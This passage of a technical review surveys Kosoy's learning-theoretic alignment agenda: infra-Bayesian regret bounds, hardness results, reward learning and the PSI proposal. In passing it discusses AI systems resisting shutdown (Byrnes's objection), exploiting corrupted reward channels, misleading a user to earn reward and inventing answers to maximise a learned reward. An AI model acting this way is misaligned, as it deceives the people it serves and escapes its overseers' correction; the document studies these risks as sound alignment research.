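To do this, it no longer treats outcomes outside the ellipsoid as impossible. Let p be the squared distance of an outcome's combined vector from the centre, measured so that p is 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. The learner scores each action by

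min over y of { r(x, y) + λp(x, y) },

and plays the action with the highest score. An outcome far from anything seen before can still count as the worst case, but only if its reward is low enough to outweigh the penalty λp. The block ends when its length times the p of its average outcome reaches 1.

With λ = 1,000, the block ends after 100 rounds if p stays at 0.01 and after 10,000 if p stays at 0.0001. In the longer block, the learner loses at most about 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in total. A large error therefore ends the block quickly, while a small one can continue because the learner loses little per round. When a block ends, the algorithm gives the block's average a weight equal to its length, since averages over longer blocks are less noisy.

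Each block then adds about λ to the regret, and there are only about log T blocks. The optimism adds roughly another 1/λ per round, so the total is about λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, that is 1,000 before constants, a tenth of the warm-up figure. No learner can improve on the exponent, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

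The constants in the regret bound are very large, however. Suppose actions and outcomes have two coordinates each, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the angle parameter S from Kosoy's thesis has its most favourable value, 1. The explicit bound then falls below the worst possible regret only after about 220 billion rounds. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

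The slowest part of the calculation is choosing an action, because the learner has to find the highest of many minimums. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to replace each minimum with a maximum over extra variables. This leaves a single maximization that may have several local peaks. Such problems are NP-hard in general, but this one needs only six quadratic constraints in any dimension, because a ball can be described by one. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the maximum as desired when the number of quadratic constraints is fixed and one of them keeps all the variables within an ellipsoid. An error of 1/T in the score adds at most 1 to the total regret. Kosoy and Pathak don't give the degree of the polynomial for the running time, and they report no experiments.

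The paper discloses that Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) rate mostly by themselves, then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found the main improvement, a rate of √T. This is some evidence for the suggestion that automated researchers could work on Kosoy's list of problems, although people had already chosen this problem and built a working algorithm.

### Small changes that make the problem NP-hard

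The result depends on the shape of the sets and the form of the equations. A *simplex* is a triangle, a tetrahedron or their counterpart in higher dimensions, and a *polytope* is any shape with flat faces, such as a cube.

| Actions | Outcomes | Effect of the action on the equations | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Shifts the constant term | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Shifts the constant term | Yes |
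| Polytope | Ball | Shifts the constant term | No |
| Ball | Simplex | Shifts the constant term | No |
| Ball | Ball | Also changes the coefficients of the outcome | No |

Each "no" assumes that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one. A simplex of actions is easy because the learner can treat its corners as a short list of options and use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners, so the list would be too long for this approach to be efficient.

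The proof for the cube uses the maximum cut problem, in which the points of a network are divided into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. An action gives each point a number between −1 and 1. The hypothesis fixes part of the outcome according to how much the numbers at the two ends of each line differ. The reward is the remaining coordinate, which the adversary pushes as low as the ball allows. Larger differences leave the adversary less room to lower the reward.

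For a network of three points that are all connected, giving every point the same number guarantees only −1. Giving one point 1 and the other two −1 puts different numbers at the ends of two of the three lines and guarantees about −0.972, which is the best possible. In general, the best action is a corner of the cube and describes a maximum cut of the network, so finding it is NP-hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis.

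If finding the best action under a known hypothesis (planning) is computationally hard, then learning is hard too. Someone who knows the hypothesis could run an efficient learner against a simulated adversary that always picks the worst outcome, then take the learner's action from a random round. If the learner's average regret is low, this action is probably close to the best one, so the learner would have solved the planning problem. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class of hypotheses where learning is hard even though planning is easy for every hypothesis in the class.

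The last two rows of the table are probably the most damaging for richer classes. A simplex is the natural set of expected outcomes when each outcome falls into one of finitely many categories, because its points are the probability distributions over those categories. The equations in the last row belong to the class in Kosoy's thesis, so no efficient learner can cover that whole class, even though it has a √T regret bound. The traps discussed earlier don't cause this difficulty, since a bandit has no irreversible actions.

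A richer class that contains one of these hard cases is at least as hard. But hardness results concern the worst case, and a class could exclude the networks that make maximum cut difficult. Appel and Kosoy's more general framework includes games with finitely many states, and it is an open question whether efficient learners exist for that framework.

### The first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The learner handles problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and a small number of hypotheses.

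The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of evaluators, each with a probability distribution and an offset. It values a policy at the lowest sum of expected reward and offset across the evaluators. The offset records the reward from possibilities that observations have ruled out. In the earlier urn example, suppose y of the 90 balls are yellow. When the agent learns that the ball it drew isn't yellow, the offset becomes y/90, the probability that it would have won with a yellow ball. Betting on black adds (60 − y)/90, for a total of 2/3 whatever y is. Betting on red can be worth as little as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

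In the first test, on four ordinary two-armed bandits, an agent with a single evaluator made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent. In the next test, the first option gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose the first option. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second.

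The infra-Bayesian agent learned nothing in this test. If the first option always gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.4, the agent would lose 0.3 per round forever. A larger class could avoid this. The earlier rule for two options avoided it by trying the more promising option and leaving it when the rewards fell short.

The third test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, open box alone. The closed box could hold $10, and the open box held $1. Taking only the closed box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched at that threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this too was a test of planning.

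The last test combined learning with uncertainty about a possible catastrophe. One option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agents didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better option also had a small chance of giving −1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worse case.

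| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward. Posterior sampling with the wrong prior did almost as badly, with a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

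The figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per play over 100 rounds. An agent that kept playing the dangerous option until its first catastrophe would then have one in about 63% of runs, close to the rate for the badly informed Bayesian agent. In the mostly safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 plays of the worse option, each adding 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent never found out that the other option was safe, because it stopped trying that option.

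The test therefore compares caution with a prior that is wrong by a factor of 99. By the same arithmetic, a Bayesian who gave the risky world a probability of just over 4% would also have avoided the better option after identifying it. Both kinds of world were among the agent's hypotheses, so the test doesn't show how it performs when the true world isn't among them. Handling that case is the main reason for infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret is still linear and that larger hypothesis classes and continuous states remain unsolved. They have begun work on multi-step decisions.

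### What the bounds say about deep networks

The most capable AI systems are neural networks, and none of the theorems so far covers one. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action. In the 2021 post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, observed that this method doesn't look Bayesian. Kosoy replied in the post that she makes no strong claims about what algorithms do internally. Ordinary Q-learning, which keeps its estimates in a table, satisfies a Bayesian regret bound, but little can be proved about the deep version because deep learning is poorly understood.

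She then made the stronger claim that a reinforcement learner only counts as reasonable if its Bayesian regret, relative to some natural prior, vanishes as γ approaches 1. She thinks deep reinforcement learning also satisfies such a bound, although no one yet knows how to describe the prior or the rate.

How strong the claim is depends on what "natural" means. If any prior counts, the claim is nearly empty, because even an agent that always plays the left arm has no regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the left arm being better. If the prior has to be simple and broad, the claim is a substantial conjecture, and the success of deep learning on very different tasks is some evidence for it. But until someone describes the prior, the claim can't be used to predict where a particular network will fail.

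Counting the functions a network can represent doesn't provide this description. A network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each has 2^(1.6 billion) possible settings. The sample-complexity formula for finite classes implies that learning to an error of 1% would take about 110 billion labelled examples, but image classifiers of that size have learned to do well from about a million. Something in the training must favour some functions over others. Theorists call this the network's inductive bias, and it serves as Kosoy's missing prior.

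Kosoy pointed to one lead, a result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues on three-layer networks that learn from a fixed dataset. These networks can learn anything that a similar network with smooth enough activation functions can express. The result describes a hypothesis class for a real training method, but it doesn't cover agents whose actions affect what they see next.

The learning-theory agenda from AISI, which cites work from 2025, describes a field that still lacks a concise, predictive theory of training. Researchers have measured precise power laws that link a model's loss to its size and the computing power used, but can't explain the mechanism behind them. The agenda also lists common engineering practices that lack a theoretical explanation, including the choice of batch size and learning rate. One approach it recommends, singular learning theory, tracks a measure of the network's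 complexity during training to detect when it moves from one kind of solution to another. This might provide early warnings, but they would not bound regret.

Byrnes doubted that anyone could prove such a bound for highly capable systems without first solving much of the alignment problem. He argued that inventing new concepts requires a system to plan its own thinking. An AI that helps someone design microscopes, for example, might need to notice a link between lenses and an area of mathematics, then make studying that area a temporary goal. A system that pursues goals of its own in this way might also find it useful to stop people from switching it off. A proof of low regret would have to rule this out.

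Kosoy agreed that thinking can itself be a form of reinforcement learning, and said that her work on agents that run programs before they act is an attempt to formalize this. She also thought her framework could represent misaligned goals as malign hypotheses in the prior. When Byrnes described her as thinking about a particular class of algorithms, she replied that she was thinking about a class of desiderata. Her reply answers the objection that regret bounds apply only to simple Bayesian learners, but Byrnes's objection is mainly about the proof, which her reply doesn't make easier.

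Even a proven bound might be too weak. AISI notes that training a model on new data as it arrives gives only an average-case regret bound, which still allows individual errors. An average regret of 0.001 over a million rounds can include complete failure in 1,000 of them.

One goal of the agenda is to prove guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for the largest models. A proposed step is to look for a prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows planning in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak achieve efficient planning for partial hypotheses, but only with a single state and without a preference for simplicity. Another goal is an algorithm whose regret stays sublinear when the environment contains traps and may also lie outside the hypothesis class, with password-guessing games as the standard test.

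## Whose reward the regret is measured against

A regret bound shows that an agent is good at obtaining whatever reward its designers gave it. If that reward differs from what people want, lower regret can mean more harm. Suppose a video service rewards its agent for viewing time. Gripping videos earn the agent 0.9 per round but leave the viewer worse off by 0.5, while useful videos earn 0.6 and leave the viewer better off by 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent with a regret of 1,000 shows gripping videos about 6,700 times, leaving viewers worse off by about 2,000 in total. An agent with a regret of 100 shows them about 9,700 times, leaving viewers worse off by about 4,700.

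A regret bound is only a result about capability unless its reward reflects what people want, as Kosoy accepted in 2018. Infra-Bayesian bounds have the same limitation. They cover agents whose hypotheses about the world are incomplete, but they take the reward function as given.

Even when a reward is well chosen, the agent can observe it incorrectly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes agents that prefer a state where a sensory error gives them the highest reward, although the true reward there is small. Standard methods do badly in such cases, even under strong simplifying assumptions. The paper investigates giving the agent richer data, such as a person's behaviour, as one remedy.

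### Rewards that take an experiment to measure

Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* is about agents in the position of someone in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa and rarely sees the result. It replaces the reward signal with an *instrumental reward function*, which the agent doesn't observe as it acts but can estimate by an experiment. The agent may have to limit its experiments, for example if they consist of asking a person, since people can't answer questions non-stop.

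Some hidden rewards can't be learned even without traps. In the earlier malaria example, the agent never finds out who recovers, so it can't learn which treatment works. Kosoy excludes such cases by making rewards depend only on differences that could show up in observations. An *instrumental state* is the full set of probabilities for what the agent would observe from now on, for every way it could act. Two situations with the same probabilities are the same state and have the same reward. A state that amounts to a coin toss between two others has the average of their rewards.

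Kosoy proves that for every continuous reward function r of this kind, there is an experiment with a bounded score f such that

r(state) = E[f(observations during the experiment)],

where the experiment starts in that state. Conversely, every experiment that is certain to end defines such a reward function.

One of her examples is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. Suppose it sorts one ball per round and gets a reward of 1 for each ball it puts in the right bin. If it guesses which metal is heavier and never checks, its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is 5,000, because it has an even chance of guessing wrong and putting every ball in the wrong bin. If it first spends ten rounds weighing the balls and gets a clear answer, its regret is 10.

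Kosoy's regret bound for this setting is Bayesian. It assumes that the agent sees which of finitely many states it is in, there are no traps, and the experiments have a limited expected length. In the long run, the main term depends on the complexity of the possible reward functions, not on that of the environment's dynamics. A smaller term depends on the dynamics, and Kosoy warns that it might be significant in practice because realistic models can have exponentially many states.

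The bound doesn't cover an agent that may have to sacrifice itself. A robot bodyguard destroyed while blocking a bullet observes nothing afterwards, so the outcomes where the person survives and where the person dies are the same instrumental state. Kosoy thinks an advisor who knows about the traps, as in delegative reinforcement learning, could make this case learnable, but the essay doesn't prove it.

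The designer still has to choose the right reward function. If the reward is a person's answer to a question, an agent that misleads the person can earn as much as one that does what the person wants.

### Regret against what the user knows

In her 2019 discussion with Demski, Kosoy mentioned a benchmark for cases where no experiment can reveal the reward. Under *subjective learnability*, the agent is compared with an optimal agent that has all of the user's knowledge, rather than one that knows the true environment. The user's knowledge includes what the user wants, so the agent can learn the reward function by communicating with the user.

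Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that treatment A cures malaria and treatment B doesn't, and puts the remaining 5% on the reverse. The AI doesn't know which one works and never sees who recovers. If it chooses at random, it cures half the patients in expectation, by the doctor's beliefs. An agent with the doctor's knowledge would choose A and cure 95%. The AI's subjective regret is therefore 0.45 per patient until it asks the doctor, and zero afterwards.

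If the doctor is wrong, the AI cures no one but still has zero subjective regret. The benchmark ties the reward to the user, but the guarantee is only as good as the user's knowledge. An AI probably can't offer more than this when nobody can observe the reward.

Kosoy said it was not difficult to imagine a communication protocol that would achieve this, which is a much weaker claim than a theorem. At the time she leaned towards a general protocol that included explanations in ordinary language. To avoid harmful messages, the AI would use quantilization, choosing at random from the best few options instead of always taking the top one. The nearest proven result is Kosoy's sublinear regret bound for an agent that can delegate to an advisor, where only the advisor sees the reward.

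### Physicalist Superimitation

*Physicalist Superimitation* (PSI), previously called PreDCA, is Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out what its user values and then acts on those values. *Superimitation* means pursuing the same goals as someone else, but considerably better. Research on inferring rewards from behaviour usually aims only to match the person or to remove random errors.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines an aligned AI as one that approximately maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function, given the user's beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, because it can start from the same beliefs and see more evidence.

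The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it would do the following:

1. Find all the agents that exist in that universe.
2. Identify which of them is the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Work out the user's utility function from how the user would act in every possible situation.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, where the utility under each hypothesis is that of the user it describes. In a more elaborate version, the possible users bargain over the policy.

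The first step relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that don't regard their own viewpoint as special. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses the theory's main tool, the *bridge transform*, to determine which computations a physical universe runs. A person's decision-making is one such computation. The AI could therefore reason about what the person would do in situations that never arise, without deciding whether the person ends at the muscles or at the edge of the brain.

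Kosoy proposes to tell agents from other computations by measuring how well a goal, expressed as a utility function, explains their behaviour. The explanation is good if the behaviour achieves high utility and the utility function is much shorter to describe than the behaviour. If the behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour also takes about 1,000 bits, so it explains nothing and scores about zero.

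The user is the agent that exchanges information with the AI most directly when the AI starts up. For example, if the AI starts up in a room where one person reads everything it writes and a camera shows it what that person does, that person is the user. The AI serves only the values the user had before the AI began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change the user's values.

Shared values aren't enough if the AI's beliefs go wrong. An AI could become convinced that it lives in a simulation and start serving the people who supposedly run it. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe reach similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose Alice, an agent like AIXI, suspects that someone is simulating her. Bob has no reason to share her suspicion, because he would expect any simulators to be interested in him.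 But if Alice watches Bob closely, a simulation of Alice also has to simulate Bob. If both were physicalist agents, they would take this into account and should give the hypothesis about the same probability. However, a crude copy of Bob might be enough to fool Alice.

| Part of the proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Which computations the universe runs | Formal definition, with theorems about its properties |
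| Which computations are agents | Tentative definition with a few proven properties |
| Which agent is the user | Informal |
| That an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function | First conjecture false, other versions open |
| That the AI and the user reach similar beliefs | Informal conjecture |
| An algorithm that a computer could run | None |

The false conjecture says that if two utility functions both explain the behaviour of an agent that acts exactly like AIXI, they must be equivalent in a certain local sense. Even a corrected version would not resolve a difficulty Kosoy points out. The AI can probably infer the utility function exactly only when the user already acts optimally, and then there is nothing to improve. With a less capable user, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the gain from pursuing it more effectively.

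The physicalist theory also restricted what an agent could value. Under its *monotonicity principle*, an agent couldn't count the running of a computation as bad, although people may well object to some computations, such as a simulation of someone suffering. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions without the restriction.

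PSI is thus a research plan, not yet an alignment guarantee. In her application for funding, Kosoy calls it one candidate approach and considers the case for a mathematical theory of agents much stronger than the case for PSI. She counts it as an advantage that PSI doesn't limit the AI's methods or the size of its impact. But without such limits, nothing in the protocol would contain the damage if the AI inferred the wrong utility function.

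### Low test error and high regret

Researchers outside the agenda have studied how errors in a learned reward affect the policy that maximizes it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret. The threshold depends on the data distribution, and for any fixed test error there are realistic distributions under which the learned reward can still lead to high regret.

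Suppose an assistant can respond to a request in three ways:

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Share of the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Short answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Confident invention | 0 | 1 | 1% |

The learned reward is exactly right 99% of the time, and its average error is 0.01. But an agent that maximizes it always invents an answer, so the agent gets a true reward of 0 and has a regret of 0.6.

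Before the agent can prefer a worse response to the best one, the errors on those two responses have to add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. If every response makes up at least a share p of the test data, then

regret ≤ average error / p.

With p = 1%, an average error of 0.001 limits the regret to 0.1. If inventions make up only 0.1% of the data, the same average error allows a regret of up to 1, which makes the learned reward in the table possible again. A PAC guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the agent changes the distribution by choosing the response that was rare in the data.

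Developers of language models often penalize a policy for moving away from a reference policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that similar problems remain with these penalties. If the reference policy in the example chooses responses in the same proportions as the test data, its average true reward is 0.555. The usual penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a coefficient of 0.1, the best policy under the learned reward still invents 42% of its answers, and its true reward falls to about 0.33. With a coefficient of 0.5, it invents only about 2%, but its true reward is 0.552, so training still makes the assistant slightly worse.

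This mismatch also matters for PSI, which infers a utility function and then maximizes it. A proof that the inferred function is accurate in typical situations would not be enough, because a powerful optimizer would search for unusual ones.

### People who are still learning

The ambiguity remains even when the observed decisions are perfect. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that two utility functions can fit the same demonstrations even though a nearly optimal policy for one is far from optimal for the other. For example, a person might always choose a certain $50 over an even chance of $0 or $100, either out of habit while being indifferent or because they strongly dislike risk. An AI that always gambles on their behalf would be optimal if they are indifferent but harmful if they strongly dislike risk.

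Real people also make mistakes while they find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a predictor that is given a person's choices but not how rewarding they are. In one example, a recommendation system suggests films to someone who is still discovering which genres they enjoy. The paper bounds the predictor's total error over time, not the number of examples it needs.

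Suppose the person's own regret after T choices is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. If there is only one state, the predictor can recommend whatever the person chose last time. Its recommendations are then the person's choices delayed by one step, so its regret is at most 1 + f(T) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the person's regret over 10,000 choices is 100, the predictor's is at most 101. With several states, the predictor can recommend the person's last choice in the current state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

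The predictor learns which option the person likes best, but not how much more they like it than the others. Someone who always watches thrillers may like comedies almost as much or hate them, and their choices would be the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method the predictor uses, there is a person whose average regret vanishes but for whom the predictor's error in estimating the rewards grows in proportion to T. An AI in this position could choose very badly for the person when their favourite option is no longer available.

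Imperfect choices can reveal more about a person's rewards than perfect ones, because their frequencies can show how much the rewards differ. In the Boltzmann model, a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the person's current estimate of its reward and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If someone watches thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30%, the difference in reward is ln 2/β, or about 0.69 for β = 1. The paper proves that a predictor based on these frequencies can estimate the rewards well if the person's own estimates converge to the truth. But the predictor has to know β, because the same frequencies would mean half that difference if β were 2.

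The person's underlying preferences stay fixed, so these theorems cover people who change their behaviour as they learn but not people whose values change.

### A theory of reward learning

Joar Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* looks for general answers to such questions, including how to specify a goal, how close a specification has to be to the right one, which learning methods get that close and how much data they need. It also covers what happens when a method's assumptions about people, such as the value of β, are slightly wrong. Learning a reward from behaviour may work if small errors in the model of human behaviour lead only to small errors in the inferred reward. If they can lead to large ones, Skalse thinks researchers should probably give up on this approach.

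The numerical difference between two reward functions can be a misleading measure of error. If one function gives two actions rewards of 0.001 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.001, the numbers are almost identical but the best action is different. Multiplying a reward function by a million changes every nonzero reward enormously but doesn't change which policy is best. Skalse therefore wants a distance that is small only when two functions favor similar policies, and ideally a regret bound in terms of that distance.

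Such a bound would supply part of what Kosoy's theorems assume. A learner with low regret on a learned reward would also have low regret on the true reward if the two rewards were close enough in this sense. Skalse thinks a mathematical theory of how to specify goals is realistic within one to three years if the work gets more attention. But such a theory wouldn't address *inner alignment*, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal it was given, which Skalse says may be the bigger problem. Kosoy's conjecture about shared beliefs is an attempt at part of that problem, so the two agendas partly complement each other.

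### Whether the theory speeds up capabilities

Better learning theory could also help people build more capable AI before anyone knows how to choose its reward. Kosoy gives deep learning theory low priority partly for this reason. She still considers it a reasonable choice for alignment researchers who are well placed to do it and disciplined enough to withhold dangerous results.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that the same concern may apply to some of its other directions. CORAL's current work is a clear example. One of its main topics is how learners can exploit the fact that complex things are made of simpler parts. In her funding application, Kosoy says that this can exponentially reduce the data and computation learners need, and that the theory might lead to competitive alternatives to deep learning. Another topic could lead to a formal account of AI systems that improve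 themselves.

So far the risk seems small, because the proven bounds are too loose and the algorithms too limited to compete with deep learning. But if the programme succeeds, an efficient general learner would be useful to anyone, whatever reward they gave it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* puts the theory of agents first and most of the work on PSI later, so the general learner could be developed before a safe way to choose its goals.

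Kosoy hopes CORAL will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on a form of superimitation. In an online discussion, she said CORAL would do this only when the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have held up both in theory and in tests on smaller models. Waiting longer would also have to be infeasible because other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She said CORAL would support a global moratorium that also applied to itself, but without one it would not promise to wait for academic consensus. CORAL would then have to decide whether its theory was ready when it had the least time to check it.

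## The results set against the agenda's own list of problems

Kosoy published a list of 18 numbered research directions in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* in April 2023. She had already done the regret analysis reported in her 2024 thesis on robust bandits, but the results in the table below came later, so she did not write the list to fit them. The table covers the directions closest to regret bounds and learnability.

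| Direction | Status in October 2026 | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Languages for hypotheses that are rich but tractable | Preliminary work | *Ambiguous Online Learning* (June 2025) |
| 3.1. Extending the bandit bounds to full reinforcement learning | Partly answered | Appel and Kosoy's bound for games (April 2025) |
| 3.2. An infra-Bayesian version of the eluder dimension | Partly answered | Appel and Kosoy's decision-estimation coefficient (April 2025) |
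| 3.3. The computational complexity of the bandit setting | Answered for a special case | Kosoy and Pathak (October 2026) |
| 3.4. Hypotheses that attach a price to each distribution | No result found | |
| 4. Guarantees from a preference for simple hypotheses | No result found | |
| 5. Competing with the closest hypothesis in the class | No result found | |
| 6. Agents that learn about computations | Preliminary work | Short notes and a talk (by early 2025) |
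| 7. Approximate planning when there are traps | No result found | |
| 8. The expanding safety envelope | No result found | |

"No result found" is a weaker verdict than "untouched", because researchers outside the agenda may have worked on the same questions under other names.

### The bandit directions

The goal of Direction 3.1 was to find bounds that cover agents in environments with states, ideally including the games of Tian and colleagues as a special case. Appel and Kosoy's framework includes those games, but play restarts after every episode, so the result doesn't cover an agent that runs without restarting.

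The eluder dimension in direction 3.2 comes from Russo and Van Roy. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each result can still surprise a learner who knows all the earlier ones. If rewards depend linearly on d unknown numbers, the eluder dimension is about d. Appel and Kosoy adapted a different measure for the same purpose. Their upper and lower bounds are still far apart, so the measure doesn't yet determine the best possible rate.

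Direction 3.3 is the closest to being settled. An efficient learner exists when actions and outcomes lie in balls, but under standard assumptions none exists for the full class in Kosoy's thesis. Kosoy and Pathak leave open which classes in between are tractable. They also ask whether learning would become easy with *oracles*, subroutines that solve some hard subproblem and whose running time isn't counted. Their example where planning is easy but learning is hard shows that a planning oracle isn't enough. Some natural set of oracles might be.

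### Other routes to nonrealizable learning

Directions 3.4 and 5 are more closely connected than their numbers suggest. A credal set either allows a distribution or excludes it. Direction 3.4 is about hypotheses that allow every distribution at a price. For an ordinary hypothesis μ, let d(μ, μ′) be its distance from another environment μ′. Kosoy defines a new hypothesis that values a policy at

min over μ′ of { E_μ′[reward] + d(μ, μ′) }.

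In effect, the adversary can pick any environment but has to compensate the agent for the environment's distance from μ. If the true environment is 0.05 from μ, an agent that learns this hypothesis gets within about 0.05 per round of the best value the hypothesis guarantees, because the compensation can't exceed that. Direction 5 requires a guarantee of this form, so a good theorem on 3.4 could also answer part of 5. The implementation by Aryal and colleagues stores similar offsets, but without a bound that makes regret sublinear.

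Direction 4 starts from the theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which covers any part of a sequence that follows a deterministic computable rule, such as the earlier case where every even-numbered bit is 1. Kosoy asks for versions that cover sequences whose regular part is random, agents that act, and predictors with limited resources. She suggests limiting memory before time because the mathematics may be easier.

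### Computations and traps

For direction 6, Kosoy proposed building on known methods for learning *automata*, simple machines with finitely many states. The learner can run the unknown automaton on any input, and it canguess the whole automaton and receive a counterexample if the guess is wrong. By doing both, it finds the right automaton after a number of questions that is polynomial in the automaton's size. When an agent has to predict what programs will output, every wrong prediction gives it a counterexample, so its total number of mistakes is limited too.

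The agent would still have to turn this knowledge into good plans. Around the turn of 2025, Kosoy wrote in a review of her own post that the framework was increasingly important but that an in-depth analysis was still pending.

In direction 7, a planner's score would be the fraction of the possible improvement over some baseline that it achieves. If the baseline earns 0.5, the best plan 0.9 and the planner's own plan 0.7, the planner scores one half. No one seems to have shown which scores an efficient planner can guarantee. For direction 8, the nearest theorem is by Plaut and colleagues, but their agent relies on a mentor, whereas direction 8 is about what an agent can discover from actions it already knows to be safe.

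### A sequence of results

The theorems on direction 3 build on each other. Appel and Kosoy tightened the bound in Kosoy's thesis and extended the theory to games, and Kosoy and Pathak then found a case that a computer can handle in polynomial time. The thesis result has appeared in a journal, and Appel and Kosoy presented theirs at the Conference on Learning Theory, so both have passed peer review. Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 paper is still a preprint.

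Kosoy and Pathak also link the work to mainstream learning theory through research on *smoothed adversaries*, which can't make any event more than 1/σ times as probable as it is under a fixed base distribution. With σ = 0.01, an event with a base probability of 0.1% can have a probability of at most 10%. The distributions such an adversary can choose form a credal set, and efficient learners exist for this case if they have an oracle that searches the hypothesis class. But those learners know the credal set from the start, while a learner in a robust bandit has to learn which credal set applies.

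Kosoy stated the problems in advance, which makes results on them somewhat better evidence of progress, though less so than it might seem. Most of the progress has been on direction 3, which extends results she already had when she wrote the list. The list had 18 directions, so some success was likely. Parts of it also overlapped with existing work. The model in direction 9 already existed under the name "regular decision process", and Dylan Foster and colleagues had, without her knowing, made significant progress on direction 11, a general measure of difficulty for reinforcement learning. She had warned that this part of the list might miss known results.

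The list can also understate progress. Hanna Gabor developed *infra-Bayesian haggling* after Kosoy wrote the list, and Kosoy described it in her later review as the most promising approach to systems of several agents.

### From bandits to a world of many objects

Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for games with n states grows with √(n³). A bandit has only one state, while a world of 20 objects with 10 possible states each has 10²⁰. For a game of that size, the bound would stay above the worst possible regret for more than 10⁶⁰ episodes.

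Direction 1 addresses this problem. Kosoy wants a language that can describe complicated environments briefly and lets an agent plan in time polynomial in the length of the description. One candidate, *compositional polytope-MDPs*, combines small decision processes by placing ones that don't interact side by side or by arranging them in a hierarchy of time scales. If the 20 objects don't interact, the description only has to cover 20 × 10 = 200 states, and the agent can find the optimal policy efficiently.

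But most real-world objects interact, and planning in a known environment is easier than learning an unknown one. Kosoy listed regret bounds for this language as future work. Around the start of 2025, researchers she had mentored had an unpublished draft on it, and she described the search for a suitable language as "still very much open". *Ambiguous Online Learning* resulted from that search, but its learner only predicts and does not act.

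*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that if the separate directions succeed, someone will still have to merge them into one theory. This could be a large task. The efficient learner handles partial hypotheses but only a single state. The bounds for games allow many states but do not provide an efficient algorithm. Kosoy's theorem on advisors deals with traps but assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

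### Researchers, money and a prize no one won

Shortly before Kosoy published the list, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding more people to a programme doesn't help much. Kosoy replied that her agenda had many problems people could work on in parallel. She planned to put considerable effort into recruiting researchers.

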